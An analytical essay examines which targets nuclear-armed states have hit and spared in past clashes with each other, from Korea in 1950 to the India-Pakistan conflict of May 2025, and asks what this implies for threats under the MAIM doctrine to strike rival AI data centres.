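# What Nuclear-Armed States Have Hit and Spared in Clashes with Each Other, and What It Implies for Strikes on AI Data Centres

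## Why do past clashes between nuclear powers matter for threats against AI data centres?

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Pairs of rivals among them, called nuclear dyads, have seldom fought each other directly. The Stimson Center essay *Four Days in May* counts the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan as only the third case of serious and deadly fighting between two nuclear states, after the border clashes between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. None of the three grew into general war, and nobody used a nuclear weapon.

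Some writers on AI policy expect or recommend that states threaten to attack the data centres where a rival builds its most capable AI systems. A government might dare to carry out such a threat if the attack could stay small, as past clashes between nuclear-armed states did. Whether it could stay small depends partly on how closely an AI data centre resembles the targets these states have hit so far.

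### Why a state might fear a rival's AI cluster

An AI cluster is a very large data centre, or group of them, in which a developer trains and runs the most capable AI systems. Training, the long computation that produces a system, and running the finished system both need large numbers of specialised chips. The hardware costs billions of dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that developers cannot easily put the buildings underground because they are so big and give off so much heat.

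Military leaders would be alarmed by a rival's progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, and even more by progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed people at nearly all cognitive work. A commercial lead in software would not alarm them by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than other states could counter them. They expect this lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months might then grow very quickly. In their example, an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia.

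In the most serious version of the fear, one nuclear power's AI disables another's arsenal, so that the first can threaten a nuclear strike without risking reprisal. Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe this case in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* but are unsure that it is feasible, because the weapons use old and simple technology, no network connects them, and submarines are hard to find in a noisy sea. But a government can act on this fear just as readily if it is mistaken. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

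### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

This fear became a strategic doctrine in March 2025, in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. The sabotage ranges from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The paper argued that great powers are already in this position because AI projects are easy to sabotage, and that states should keep the arrangement and make it more orderly.

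Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates these two claims and fills in the ladder between the ends, partly from his own thinking. Above cyberattacks he places deniable sabotage, then the killing of researchers, then conventional missile strikes on data centres and power grids, with nuclear use at the top. He expects actions to become much less likely higher up the ladder. He notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas a physical strike on a rival's civilian AI project would fall far outside currently accepted conduct. MAIM's threat of physical strikes is therefore the part to test against the history of clashes between nuclear-armed states.

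MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first blow, but the two work differently. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which persuades an adversary that its attempt would fail. Mutual assured destruction relies on punishment, while MAIM is closer to denial because the threatened act is to wreck the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on anyone being able to identify the saboteur. At the upper rungs of escalation, a state that carries out the threat therefore has to strike first, on the home soil of a nuclear power that has not attacked it.

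Delaney estimates the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, would slow AI development. He treats China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader in AI, though he notes that the roles could be swapped. For this to happen, China must expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops artificial superintelligence (about 70%), China must then act on that expectation enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplied together, these give roughly a one-in-four chance. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and the second covers cyberattacks as well as missiles, so his estimate for physical strikes alone would presumably be lower. Fear of escalation comes first among his reasons for doubting that China would act.

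Others share this doubt. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the threat's credibility questionable and its red lines unclear. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint and resilience. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that the risk of nuclear escalation rises both under a regime of AI deterrence and in a race without deterrence, and leaves open which is worse.

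The idea has moved closer to policy. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes asks the US government to consider how it might stop China from reaching AGI first, with military strikes on Chinese data centres among the options. Critics called this reckless, according to *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, in what The Laconia Daily Sun describes as the first deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centres. But neither Iran nor the Emirates has nuclear weapons, so the attack doesn't show what would happen if one nuclear-armed state struck another's data centres.

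### How nuclear-armed rivals keep a fight small

The vocabulary for this problem comes from the Cold War. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, that vocabulary is still useful to writers on AI if they use it carefully.

A limited clash is fighting in which both sides refrain from using some of their weapons and from attacking some places or targets within reach. This restraint is mostly tacit, because enemies rarely sign an agreement mid-fight on what they will spare. Each side has to infer the other's limits from its conduct, which requires thresholds. A threshold is a line that both sides can recognise, such as a border or a class of target. Both sides see crossing it as a change in the kind of war. "No nuclear weapons" is a better threshold than "not too much damage" because a breach of it is unmistakable. Governments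 often announce the lines they mean to keep. In May 2025, for example, India called its opening strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory", and Pakistani defence officials said that they would hit military targets and spare civilian ones (RANE 2025).

The usual explanation for why nuclear-armed rivals fight at all is the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in the 1960s and Robert Jervis developed in the 1980s. According to this theory, nuclear weapons make all-out war less likely and so make small clashes safer to start. Neither side can gain from a nuclear exchange, and each knows that the other knows this, so a state may launch a small attack expecting its victim to prefer a small reply to mutual ruin. The Stimson Center applies the idea to South Asia, where India's responses to terror attacks have grown from raids across the line of control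 in Kashmir in 2016, to an air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019, to a much wider operation in 2025. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, calls this normalisation of limited force "alarming".

The paradox describes what governments expect, and they can be wrong. A strike may anger the victim more than the attacker foresaw, or hit something nobody meant to hit. If a small clash had no chance of growing, nuclear weapons would give neither side a reason for restraint within it. The paradox also assumes that the stakes are low. Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with nuclear weapons over the invasion of Ukraine, because too little was at stake for Americans to risk a Russian counterstrike, but that a threat to answer an invasion of American soil would probably still be credible. An attacker can therefore count less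 on a mild response when the victim has more to lose.

Strategists also sort attacks by what the victim loses. Counterforce attacks hit military forces, such as missiles, air bases or troops, while countervalue attacks hit what a society values, including its cities, people and industries. The same kind of weapon can be used for either. The United States clustered its missile silos in the thinly populated Upper Midwest, a "nuclear sponge" that would draw Soviet warheads away from the cities (The Intercept, 2026). Many targets, such as a refinery that supplies both army tanks and civilian cars, fit neither category neatly.

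Suppose that a state fires one missile at an empty hut on its neighbour's border and, in another year, fires the same kind of missile at the neighbour's largest refinery. Nobody dies in either strike, though at the refinery this is luck. The hut is a peripheral target, one whose loss barely changes national power. The neighbour can rebuild it in a week, and its government can ignore the strike, protest, or destroy a hut in return. The refinery is a strategic homeland asset, a site whose loss would damage the economy, the industry or the power to wage or deter war. Without it, fuel runs short and prices rise, and the general staff has to consider whether the missile was the start of a larger attack. Retaliating in kind would now mean striking the attacker's own refinery.

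### The inference that a credible threat would need

A government that wanted to threaten a rival's AI clusters without starting a general war would have to believe something like the following.

1. Nuclear-armed states have struck each other.
2. Those clashes stayed limited.
3. A strike on an AI cluster would be another limited strike.
4. Therefore, a strike on an AI cluster could stay limited too.

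Hendrycks and Khoja do not make this argument. Their nearest precedent for MAIM is American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Delaney cites the record of nuclear rivals as a reason for caution, arguing that deterrence has so far prevented major direct conflict between them and that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that a strike on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intended. The inference is therefore best treated as an assumption that nobody has stated but that the threat needs if it is to be credible at a tolerable risk to the state making it. The threat might well also be credible if that state feared a rival's ASI enough to accept a general war to prevent it, but its credibility would then not depend on past clashes.

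Steps 1 and 2 are historical claims and broadly true. Step 3 is the problem, because "limited" can mean two things. A strike can be limited in its means, with few missiles, no nuclear warheads and no troops across the border, or it can be limited in what it takes from the victim. The earlier clashes were limited in both ways, since the two sides held back weapons and hit only targets such as border posts, militant camps and military bases. We therefore can't tell from those clashes which kind of limit kept them small.

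If step 3 is only about means, it may well be true, but step 4 does not follow, because the victims in the earlier clashes also lost little, and that might not be true of the new strike. If step 3 also covers the victim's loss, the conclusion has better support, but it still has to be shown that a cluster matters to its owner about as little as a border post or a single air base does. On either reading, the argument assumes that the targets are alike in whatever respect kept the earlier fighting small, and the four steps contain no evidence for that. An analyst at the Modern War Institute expects the largest AI campuses to become "strategic high value targets", which suggests that losing one would matter far more than losing a hut.

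Step 4 claims only that the strike *could* stay limited. Almost any attack could, and a government deciding whether to launch one needs to know how likely that is. A better defence of step 4 is that the limits can change over time. India hit things in 2025 that it had left alone in 2019, without a general war, and perhaps data centres could also become a recognised class of target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, similarly suggests that a state might be able to demonstrate that its retaliatory strikes would hit only data centres and never population centres. That would set a threshold, but it would not reduce the loss to the state whose data centres were hit.

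The first question is whether strikes on AI clusters fall outside the tolerated range, meaning the kinds of attack that one nuclear-armed state has made on another without provoking general or nuclear war. They could fall outside it merely because nobody has yet had a reason to hit a cluster, so the second question is how a target's value affects escalation.

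## What have nuclear-armed states actually hit when they fought each other?

Finding the tolerated range requires a list of targets, and that list is short. Christopher Clary, the political scientist who wrote the Stimson Center's essay on May 2025, counts three cases of serious fighting between nuclear states. He also says May 2025 was only the second time that one nuclear state had used air power on another's territory. The first was a smaller exchange between India and Pakistan in 2019.

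Both counts leave out the Korean War. Soviet and American pilots fought each other over Korea for more than two years, which both sides hid, and in October 1950 two American jets attacked an airfield inside the Soviet Union by mistake. Clary presumably means only fighting that governments intended and admitted to, and on that reading his counts are correct. The Korean cases still belong on the list because they can show something about what a nuclear power will tolerate.

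### Aircraft, border guards and mountain posts, 1950–1999

When the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States had several hundred atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had tested its first less than a year before and had only a handful. From November 1950, Soviet pilots based across the border in China flew MiG-15 jet fighters against American aircraft over the north of Korea. Their aircraft carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and they were ordered to stay away from the front line and the open sea, where the Americans might capture a pilot who bailed out. The US government knew that Soviet pilots were flying but did not disclose it. The Soviet Union put its own losses at about 335 aircraft and 120 pilots killed. American losses to Soviet pilots are harder to establish, because both air forces claimed more kills than they made and Chinese and North Korean pilots were fighting in the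 same area. The targets were almost all aircraft in flight over a third country, and neither government deliberately attacked the other's homeland.

The attack on Soviet soil came a few weeks before that air war started. On 8 October 1950 two American F-80 jets looking for an airfield in North Korea got lost and opened fire on Sukhaya Rechka, a Soviet military airfield near Vladivostok, about 100 kilometres from the Korean border. They damaged several parked aircraft and killed nobody. Moscow protested. Within two weeks Washington admitted the error, told the United Nations that it had relieved the officer responsible, and offered to pay for the damage. The Soviet Union moved jet fighters into the area but did not retaliate. So an attack well inside a nuclear power's territory did not lead to a wider war, though it did little damage and the attacker apologised.

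On 2 March 1969, less than five years after China acquired nuclear weapons, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri river that both countries claimed and the Soviets called Damansky. The ambush killed 31 guards. On 15 March the two sides fought a larger battle there with tanks and armoured vehicles, and Soviet guns and rocket launchers shelled Chinese positions on the far bank, a few kilometres inside China. Moscow put its dead for the month at 58. China's dead numbered some dozens by Chinese figures and several hundred by Soviet ones. In August, on the border between Soviet Kazakhstan and Xinjiang, Soviet troops killed between 20 and 30 Chinese soldiers and lost two of their own. Moscow hinted that year at an attack on China's nuclear sites, but it struck only targets close to the border.

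India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Over the following winter and spring, Pakistani soldiers, whom Pakistan's government at first described as Kashmiri militants, occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line of control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir. Some of the posts were up to about ten kilometres inside, and from them the Pakistanis could shell the road that supplies the Indian region of Ladakh. They also blew up an Indian ammunition depot in the town of Kargil. Between May and July 1999 India retook the posts with infantry, heavy artillery and air strikes, but the Indian government forbade its pilots to cross the line. India counts 527 of its soldiers killed. Pakistan has acknowledged about 450 deaths on its side, and Indian estimates of the Pakistani dead are higher.

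Kargil is the deadliest fighting that two nuclear states have openly conducted, and all of it took place in disputed territory. The Ladakh road mattered a lot to the Indian army, but losing it for a season would have barely changed India's national power.

### Militant camps in 2016 and 2019

In September 2016 militants killed 19 Indian soldiers at Uri, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Eleven days later Indian special forces with infantry weapons crossed the line of control on foot at several points, went one to three kilometres in, and attacked. *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026) describes the targets as militant bases and staging areas. Indian officials spoke of heavy casualties among the militants, and press reports put them in the dozens. Pakistan acknowledged two dead soldiers but blamed ordinary fire across the line and denied that any raid had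 taken place, so it had nothing it needed to retaliate for.

India's next reprisal went further, striking outside disputed Kashmir. A suicide bomber killed 40 paramilitary police at Pulwama in February 2019, and on 26 February Indian jets dropped guided bombs on a hilltop near Balakot, in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, about 50 kilometres beyond the line of control. India said the site was a training camp of Jaish-e-Mohammed, the militant group that had claimed the bombing, and claimed to have killed a very large number of militants. Pakistan reported damaged trees and no deaths, and independent analysts using satellite images found the main buildings still standing.

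Pakistan responded the next day. Its aircraft dropped bombs near Indian army positions a few kilometres across the line, and its government said they had deliberately aimed at open ground. In the air fight that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured the pilot, whom it released two days later. The only confirmed deaths from the air operations occurred when Indian air defences accidentally shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing the six airmen aboard and a civilian on the ground.

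In 2020, Indian and Chinese troops fought without firearms at Galwan and nearby points on their Himalayan border. More than twenty soldiers died, most from blows, falls or cold. Clary leaves the episode out of his count.

### May 2025, day by day

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India held Pakistan responsible, and Pakistan denied any part in it.

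**7 May.** Shortly after midnight India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. Seven were near the frontier, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and two in the Pakistani province of Punjab, and the Indian army appears to have hit those with guided artillery and drones. The other two, also in Punjab, were in the cities of Muridke, about 30 kilometres from the border, and Bahawalpur, about 100 kilometres from it. Both had housed anti-Indian militant groups for decades, Lashkar-e-Taiba at Muridke and Jaish-e-Mohammed at Bahawalpur, and observers had thought them too sensitive for India to attack. The Indian air force hit them with cruise missiles and glide bombs. According to Clary, nobody had struck so deep into Pakistani Punjab since the war of 1971, when neither country had nuclear weapons. Lalwani and colleagues add that most of Pakistan's political and military leaders come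 from the province.

Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, including 15 children. India claimed to have killed more than 100 terrorists. Clary doubts this because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had reportedly moved some people out of places India might attack. He thinks India chose the two cities mainly to send a political signal, and only secondarily to damage the groups.

India spared Pakistan's armed forces that night, including their air defences. Later studies report that Indian officials told Pakistani contacts this, according to Ladwig's *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (2026). Ladwig found no sign in open sources of deliberate attacks on major sites that serve both the economy and the military. Sparing Pakistan's forces left Indian aircraft exposed, and within hours Pakistan shot some of them down over India. Pakistan claimed six, while Clary finds supporting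 evidence for up to four and Ladwig for at least two.

**8 and 9 May.** On the night of 7–8 May Pakistan sent drones, and perhaps missiles, towards fifteen places in northern and western India, by the Indian government's count. Most of the drones were cheap and did little harm. India responded in the morning by attacking air-defence radars with loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area in search of a target and then dive into it. India said it had put one radar in Lahore out of action. Pakistan reported attacks or interceptions at eleven sites, with four soldiers wounded and one civilian killed. The following night Pakistan sent more drones, and India attacked four air-defence sites and claimed to have destroyed one radar.

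India described its reply as "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Few Pakistanis can have agreed. Their military spokesmen had publicly denied sending any drones, so the Indian response looked like fresh aggression. Clary points out that even those who believed India's account might have thought the reply disproportionate. Pakistan's drones had gone to fairly small cities, while India's went to Karachi and Lahore, the two largest in Pakistan. Both governments were aiming mainly at military equipment by then, but hitting a radar could still look like escalation because of where it was.

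It is unclear how large the drone raids were. Australia's Air and Space Power Centre (2025) estimates that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones against 26 locations in one wave. Ladwig cites a Swiss military historian's estimate of over 300 on the first night and about 600 on the second, but India says it engaged 600 in the entire conflict.

On 10 May India moved on to air bases, in what Ladwig reconstructs as two waves. Between about two and five in the morning it struck Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi, the drone base at Murid, and the air bases at Rahim Yar Khan, Rafiqui and Sukkur. At about ten it struck runways at Sargodha, a maintenance building for F-16 fighters at Jacobabad, and a hangar at Bholari that housed radar-warning aircraft. Some of these bases are well over 100 kilometres from India. The blasts at Nur Khan woke people in Islamabad, the capital. An Indian air marshal said afterwards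 that the aim had been to "strike where it would hurt".

General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, has since described the second wave in an account quoted in DNA's *Operation Sindoor*. He said Pakistan had already telephoned that morning to ask for talks when the head of the air force asked him whether to hit Sargodha. Chauhan told him to go ahead and to find two more targets. One was to be Skardu, in the far north, but the weather turned and the air force attacked Bholari instead. Chauhan said India meant to deliver the last strike. If he remembers correctly, India hit some of the most valuable targets of the conflict after Pakistan had asked for talks.

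Pakistan attacked Indian air bases that night with larger drones and, for the first time in a conflict with India, conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles. One missile seems to have reached Sirsa, about 130 kilometres inside India, before Indian defences intercepted it. Pakistan claimed heavy damage at fifteen bases. India admitted limited damage at four places (Udhampur, Pathankot, Adampur and Bhuj), and Clary, writing later in May, found no image of serious damage at any of them. The two armies' operations chiefs agreed on a ceasefire by telephone that afternoon.

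Clary estimates that fewer than 200 people died on both sides combined. Shelling and small-arms fire along the line of control in Kashmir killed more than 50 people, and he thinks it may have caused most of the deaths. India did not publish the names of six servicemen killed in the fighting until June 2026, according to The Week's *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor* (2026). As of autumn 2026, India and Pakistan were not known to have exchanged strikes again.

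### How many bases, and how badly damaged?

Estimates of how many Pakistani bases India hit run from six to fifteen, depending largely on what counts as a base. The Washington Post found damage at six airfields in satellite images. India's defence ministry claimed hits on eight air bases and two radar sites, as bne IntelliNews' *India releases satellite imagery confirming strikes hit key Pakistani military installations* reported at the time. Clary lists eleven sites for the last night: seven air bases, Murid, and the radar stations at Chunian, Arifwala and Pasrur.

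The trade magazine Vayu Aerospace's *Operation Sindoor (11 & 12 May 2025)* also lists eleven sites, but it calls all of them bases and includes Skardu, which by Chauhan's account India never struck. A second Vayu Aerospace list names fifteen places, including army bases. The Indian defence ministry's later, shorter list, given in Outlook India's *Operation Sindoor*, has seven named bases, six radars and two missile sites. It drops Rafiqui, where nobody has found visible damage. India probably hit about seven or eight air bases.

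Jeffrey Lewis, a satellite-image analyst at the Middlebury Institute, concluded in May 2025 that India had damaged the bases but not in a way that would disable them. Repairs to the runway at Sargodha were visible by 11 May. India's defence ministry now claims much more damage, including several F-16s destroyed or damaged at Jacobabad, a radar-warning aircraft and a number of large drones. Clary had found no clear evidence that India hit any aircraft in the hangars. ThePrint's *Fresh satellite images reveal extent of damage at Nur Khan airbase* reports that Pakistan had pulled down an entire complex beside the point of impact by 23 May, which suggests that the first assessments of the damage there were too low.

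This seems to be the first time that one nuclear power deliberately attacked another's air bases. According to Vayu Aerospace, the Indian military called it the first time that any country had damaged a nuclear power's air bases, but that is wrong. The Americans had damaged one by mistake at Sukhaya Rechka, and Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, had struck Russian bomber bases starting in 2022.

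### Does "never" survive?

Several reports from May 2025 bear on whether nuclear-armed states have ever struck one another's strategic homeland assets.

Two of them concern hydropower. Pakistan's military said that Indian fire had damaged the intake of the Neelum–Jhelum plant, a 969-megawatt station in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, on the first night. India's foreign secretary called the claim a fabrication. A tunnel fault had shut the plant down a year earlier, so the damage, whatever its cause, did not reduce Pakistan's electricity supply at the time. On the Indian side of the Line of Control, the force that guards the Uri hydropower stations said in November 2025 that Pakistani drones had targeted the stations on the same night, but that its men had stopped the drones. It reported no damage.

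Neither case is well established. In each, the only firm account comes from the side that says it was the victim. Both installations are also close to a line across which two armies were firing artillery, so a shell could have hit the intake by accident. The cases are too weak to show that either state deliberately attacked the other's power supply, but they make it unsafe to say that neither tried.

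Civilians near the front suffered. The Indian defence ministry accuses Pakistan of attacking places of worship, schools and medical centres between 8 and 10 May, and Clary notes that both armies have for decades fired on villages near the line when tension rises. These attacks often kill more people than the long-range strikes do, but they do little to weaken either state.

Rahim Yar Khan comes closer to an economic target, because civilian airliners use its runway. An imagery expert told The Tribune that Indian strikes had damaged both the runway and the VIP terminal. But India lists it as an air base, and a provincial airport is a small part of a country's transport. The case mostly shows that an attack on a site with both military and civilian uses will also affect its civilian use.

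The hardest cases for "never" are military sites. Nur Khan shares a large cantonment with the Strategic Plans Division, which plans and manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. The division's offices are more than a kilometre from the base, and Clary judges that India stayed "several doors away" from a nuclear target. But the Indian air marshal who described the strike made a point of reminding his audience that the base was, in effect, Islamabad. According to The Tribune's expert, the targets at Nur Khan and Murid were underground command centres. NDTV published an image of a crater 30 metres from the entrance to a probable underground facility at Murid, and CAPSS, an Indian institute for the study of air power, claims that India hit at least two deeply buried sites.

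Ladwig reports that satellite images confirm strikes on the entrances of underground complexes near Murid and Sargodha. The complex near Sargodha is reputed to hold some of Pakistan's nuclear warheads. He finds no evidence that India was aiming at warheads, and takes India's silence about these strikes as a sign that it knew how sensitive they were. In its introduction to a Swiss study on which Ladwig partly relies, the French defence site Theatrum Belli suspects that both governments deliberately left out some episodes.

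In May 2025 rumours spread that India had bombed Kirana Hills, a range about ten kilometres from Sargodha with long-standing links to Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Indian air force denied it, and Clary found next to no evidence for it. In August 2026 General Chauhan, by then retired, told an audience in Delhi that a loitering munition sent to hunt for radars "must have come and hit one of those hills" by accident. The Tribune's *Former CDS’s Kirana Hills remarks raise questions on India’s Operation Sindoor* treats this as a reversal of the official position, but Chauhan was inferring the hit from how such weapons behave when they find no target and from smoke he had seen on Pakistani television. The International Atomic Energy Agency had ruled out a radiation leak in 2025, but a small warhead exploding on a hillside would not have caused one.

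If Chauhan is right, India hit nuclear-linked ground unintentionally and then denied it for fifteen months. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, borrows a RAND Corporation distinction between escalation that a government chooses, escalation that results from misjudging how the other side will see an action, and escalation that starts with an accident, such as a technical failure or a mistaken target. The Kirana Hills strike would have been an accident, like the one on Sukhaya Rechka. India also fired a cruise missile accidentally in March 2022, which landed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan and killed nobody. None of these accidents led to war, but three lucky outcomes are weak evidence that a fourth accident would end the same way, especially if the weapon hits something more important than a hillside or parked aircraft.

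India deliberately struck air bases and command centres that Pakistan relies on for its defence, and some of these strikes landed near nuclear facilities. It is therefore wrong to say that nuclear-armed states never attack each other's important sites. The evidence so far does fit the narrower claim that no nuclear-armed state has deliberately destroyed a major industrial or economic site in another's homeland.

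### Targets, depth and deaths compared

| Clash | What the attacker hit | Depth inside the rival's territory | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet–American air war over Korea, 1950–53 | Aircraft in flight | None; over a third country | About 120 Soviet pilots; American number disputed |
| Sukhaya Rechka, October 1950 (mistake) | Parked aircraft at a Soviet airfield | About 100 km | None |
| Sino-Soviet border, 1969 | Border guards, troops, artillery positions | A few km at most | About 60 Soviet; Chinese from dozens to several hundred |
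| Kargil, 1999 | Mountain posts, a supply road, an ammunition depot | Up to about 10 km, in disputed territory | About 1,000 or more |
| Indian raids, 2016 | Militant staging areas | 1–3 km | Two by Pakistan's account; dozens by Indian accounts |
| Balakot, 26 February 2019 | Alleged militant camp | About 50 km | None confirmed |
| Pakistan's reply, 27 February 2019 | Open ground near army positions; one aircraft | A few km | None from the bombs; seven from Indian fire on an Indian helicopter |
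| Galwan, 2020 | Soldiers, without firearms | On the disputed border | More than 20 |
| India, 7 May 2025 | Nine sites linked to militants | Up to about 100 km | 40 civilians (Pakistan) or over 100 militants (India) |
| Both sides, 8–9 May 2025 | Air-defence radars; Indian towns and bases | Lahore, Karachi; western and northern India | One civilian by Pakistan's account |
| Both sides, 10 May 2025 | Air bases, command centres, radars | Well over 100 km | Part of a four-day total below 200 |

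India's reach has grown with every reprisal since Kargil, from at most three kilometres in 2016 to about 50 in 2019 and well over 100 in 2025. Its targets have also become more sensitive. By far the largest jump came during the 2025 conflict, when India went from hitting militant buildings to radars to air bases in just over three days. Pakistan's reach into India has grown too, from a few kilometres in 2019 to about 130 in 2025.

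This entire trend comes from three Indian reprisals in a single rivalry, so it is little evidence of how China and the United States would behave. It also depends on the starting date. A list that starts in 1950 has an accidental attack 100 kilometres deep at the top.

Deaths have not risen as strikes have reached deeper. Kargil killed at least five times as many people as the four days of May 2025, yet McClafferty calls the 2025 clash the most severe confrontation between India and Pakistan since 1971. Observers who rank the clashes this way seem to judge them by where the strikes landed and what they hit. The methods changed too. The fighting in 1969 and 1999 was over ground, and soldiers died taking it. In 2025, as far as Clary can tell, no piloted aircraft crossed the border, and neither army tried to hold a post on the other side. India could strike deeper partly because it no longer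 had to send anyone across.

The missiles that reached Jacobabad and Bholari could also have reached many of Pakistan's power stations, refineries and factories, but no one has shown that India fired any at these sites.

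## Why were the most valuable targets spared?

Weapon range alone does not explain why India spared Pakistan's refineries in May 2025. Four explanations for why states spare such sites are worth testing, and more than one could apply to the same clash.

The obvious explanation is fear of escalation. The attacker saw a use for hitting a valuable target but held back because of what the victim might do next. If this is right, there should be cases in which a government discussed such a target, had the weapons to hit it, and decided against it because of the likely response. The same rivals should also have been less careful with each other before they had nuclear weapons.

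Alternatively, the states may have chosen targets connected to their dispute. States that fight over a river island or a militant group attack border guards or militant camps, because a refinery has nothing to do with either. If this explanation is right, industry should be missing from their plans as well as from the list of targets they hit. The explanation also gives no reason to expect restraint when the dispute is about the valuable site itself.

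Alternatively, the attacker may have lacked the means to hit the most valuable targets. If so, we would expect the spared targets to be out of range or too well defended, and governments to start hitting them once they acquire better weapons.

The last possibility is that the fighting ended before either side reached the most valuable targets. If so, the range of targets should widen from day to day, and more valuable ones should be next when a ceasefire comes. A clash that lasted for months should reach the most valuable targets.

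A government considering a strike on a rival's AI cluster would want to know which of these explanations is true. If fear was the reason, the leaders who faced the choice judged such strikes too dangerous, but under the other three explanations they may never have had to make that judgment.

### A record of contained clashes only

No attacker in these cases destroyed a site of great national value, so the cases can't show what would have happened if one had. The Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling compared the approach to nuclear war to a curved slope on which a person might slip. The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* adds a thick fog, in which the only way to learn how steep the slope gets is to take another step.

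A good outcome can also hide how close a crisis came to a bad one. Lewis recalls in *Night of Murder* that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, had thought he knew where the red lines were, but learned only thirty years later that Soviet nuclear weapons had been on the island. An American invasion would almost certainly have drawn a nuclear response. The targets that governments considered and then spared can therefore help explain why leaders stopped, but they don't show whether it would have been safe to continue.

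### China's nuclear sites, 1969

In 1969 the Soviet Union hinted that it might destroy China's nuclear installations. These are the closest parallel to an AI cluster among the targets that one nuclear power has considered hitting in another, because the aim would have been to stop a rival's strategic programme before it matured.

*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010), a study for the American research organisation CNA, traces the Soviet hints month by month. After the second battle on Zhenbao in March, Moscow put its rocket forces in the Far East on alert for several days and broadcast boasts in Mandarin about their reach. It then denied having threatened anybody. In June it moved bombers to Siberia and Mongolia, where they practised attacks on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would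 do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Moscow also sounded out several foreign Communist parties.

Beijing had dismissed the broadcasts but took the soundings seriously. When the director of the CIA told reporters about them on 27 August, China's leaders immediately ordered preparations to evacuate cities and move critical industries out of them. On 11 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport, and border talks opened on 20 October. The Soviet Union never attacked the sites.

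Lack of means explains little of this restraint. The CIA believed that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, all of them vulnerable, though Soviet planners could not be certain of destroying every weapon. The subject of the dispute explains even less, because the two states were fighting over a border and Moscow threatened targets that had nothing to do with it.

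Fear is a better explanation, though Moscow feared China's army more than its nuclear weapons. According to Gerson, most Soviet military specialists thought China's nuclear arsenal was too small to survive a first strike. They worried that Chinese troops could cross the border in large numbers, threaten Vladivostok and Khabarovsk, cut the Trans-Siberian Railway and then fight a guerrilla war for years. Zhou played on this fear at the airport by telling Kosygin that China would regard an attack on its nuclear bases as war and would fight to the end.

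The main source for the argument inside the Soviet leadership is the memoir of Arkady Shevchenko, a diplomat who later defected. He wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to remove the Chinese threat for good with a massive nuclear attack. In his account, Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, replied that this would mean world war, and that even a limited strike on China's nuclear sites would leave the Soviet Union facing a huge country that would not stop fighting. Ogarkov's reply is almost exactly what the fear explanation predicts, but the account comes from a single defector.

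Gerson himself, however, finds no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike, and thinks it used the hints to push Beijing into talks. Moscow may have given more thought to a conventional air attack, which the CIA considered the most attractive Soviet military option, though one that still risked a long war. If Gerson is right, there may have been no planned attack for the Soviets to abandon out of fear, and they got negotiations without bombing anything. The case still supports fear of escalation more than any other explanation, because Ogarkov, the CIA and Zhou all saw escalation as the danger of a strike.

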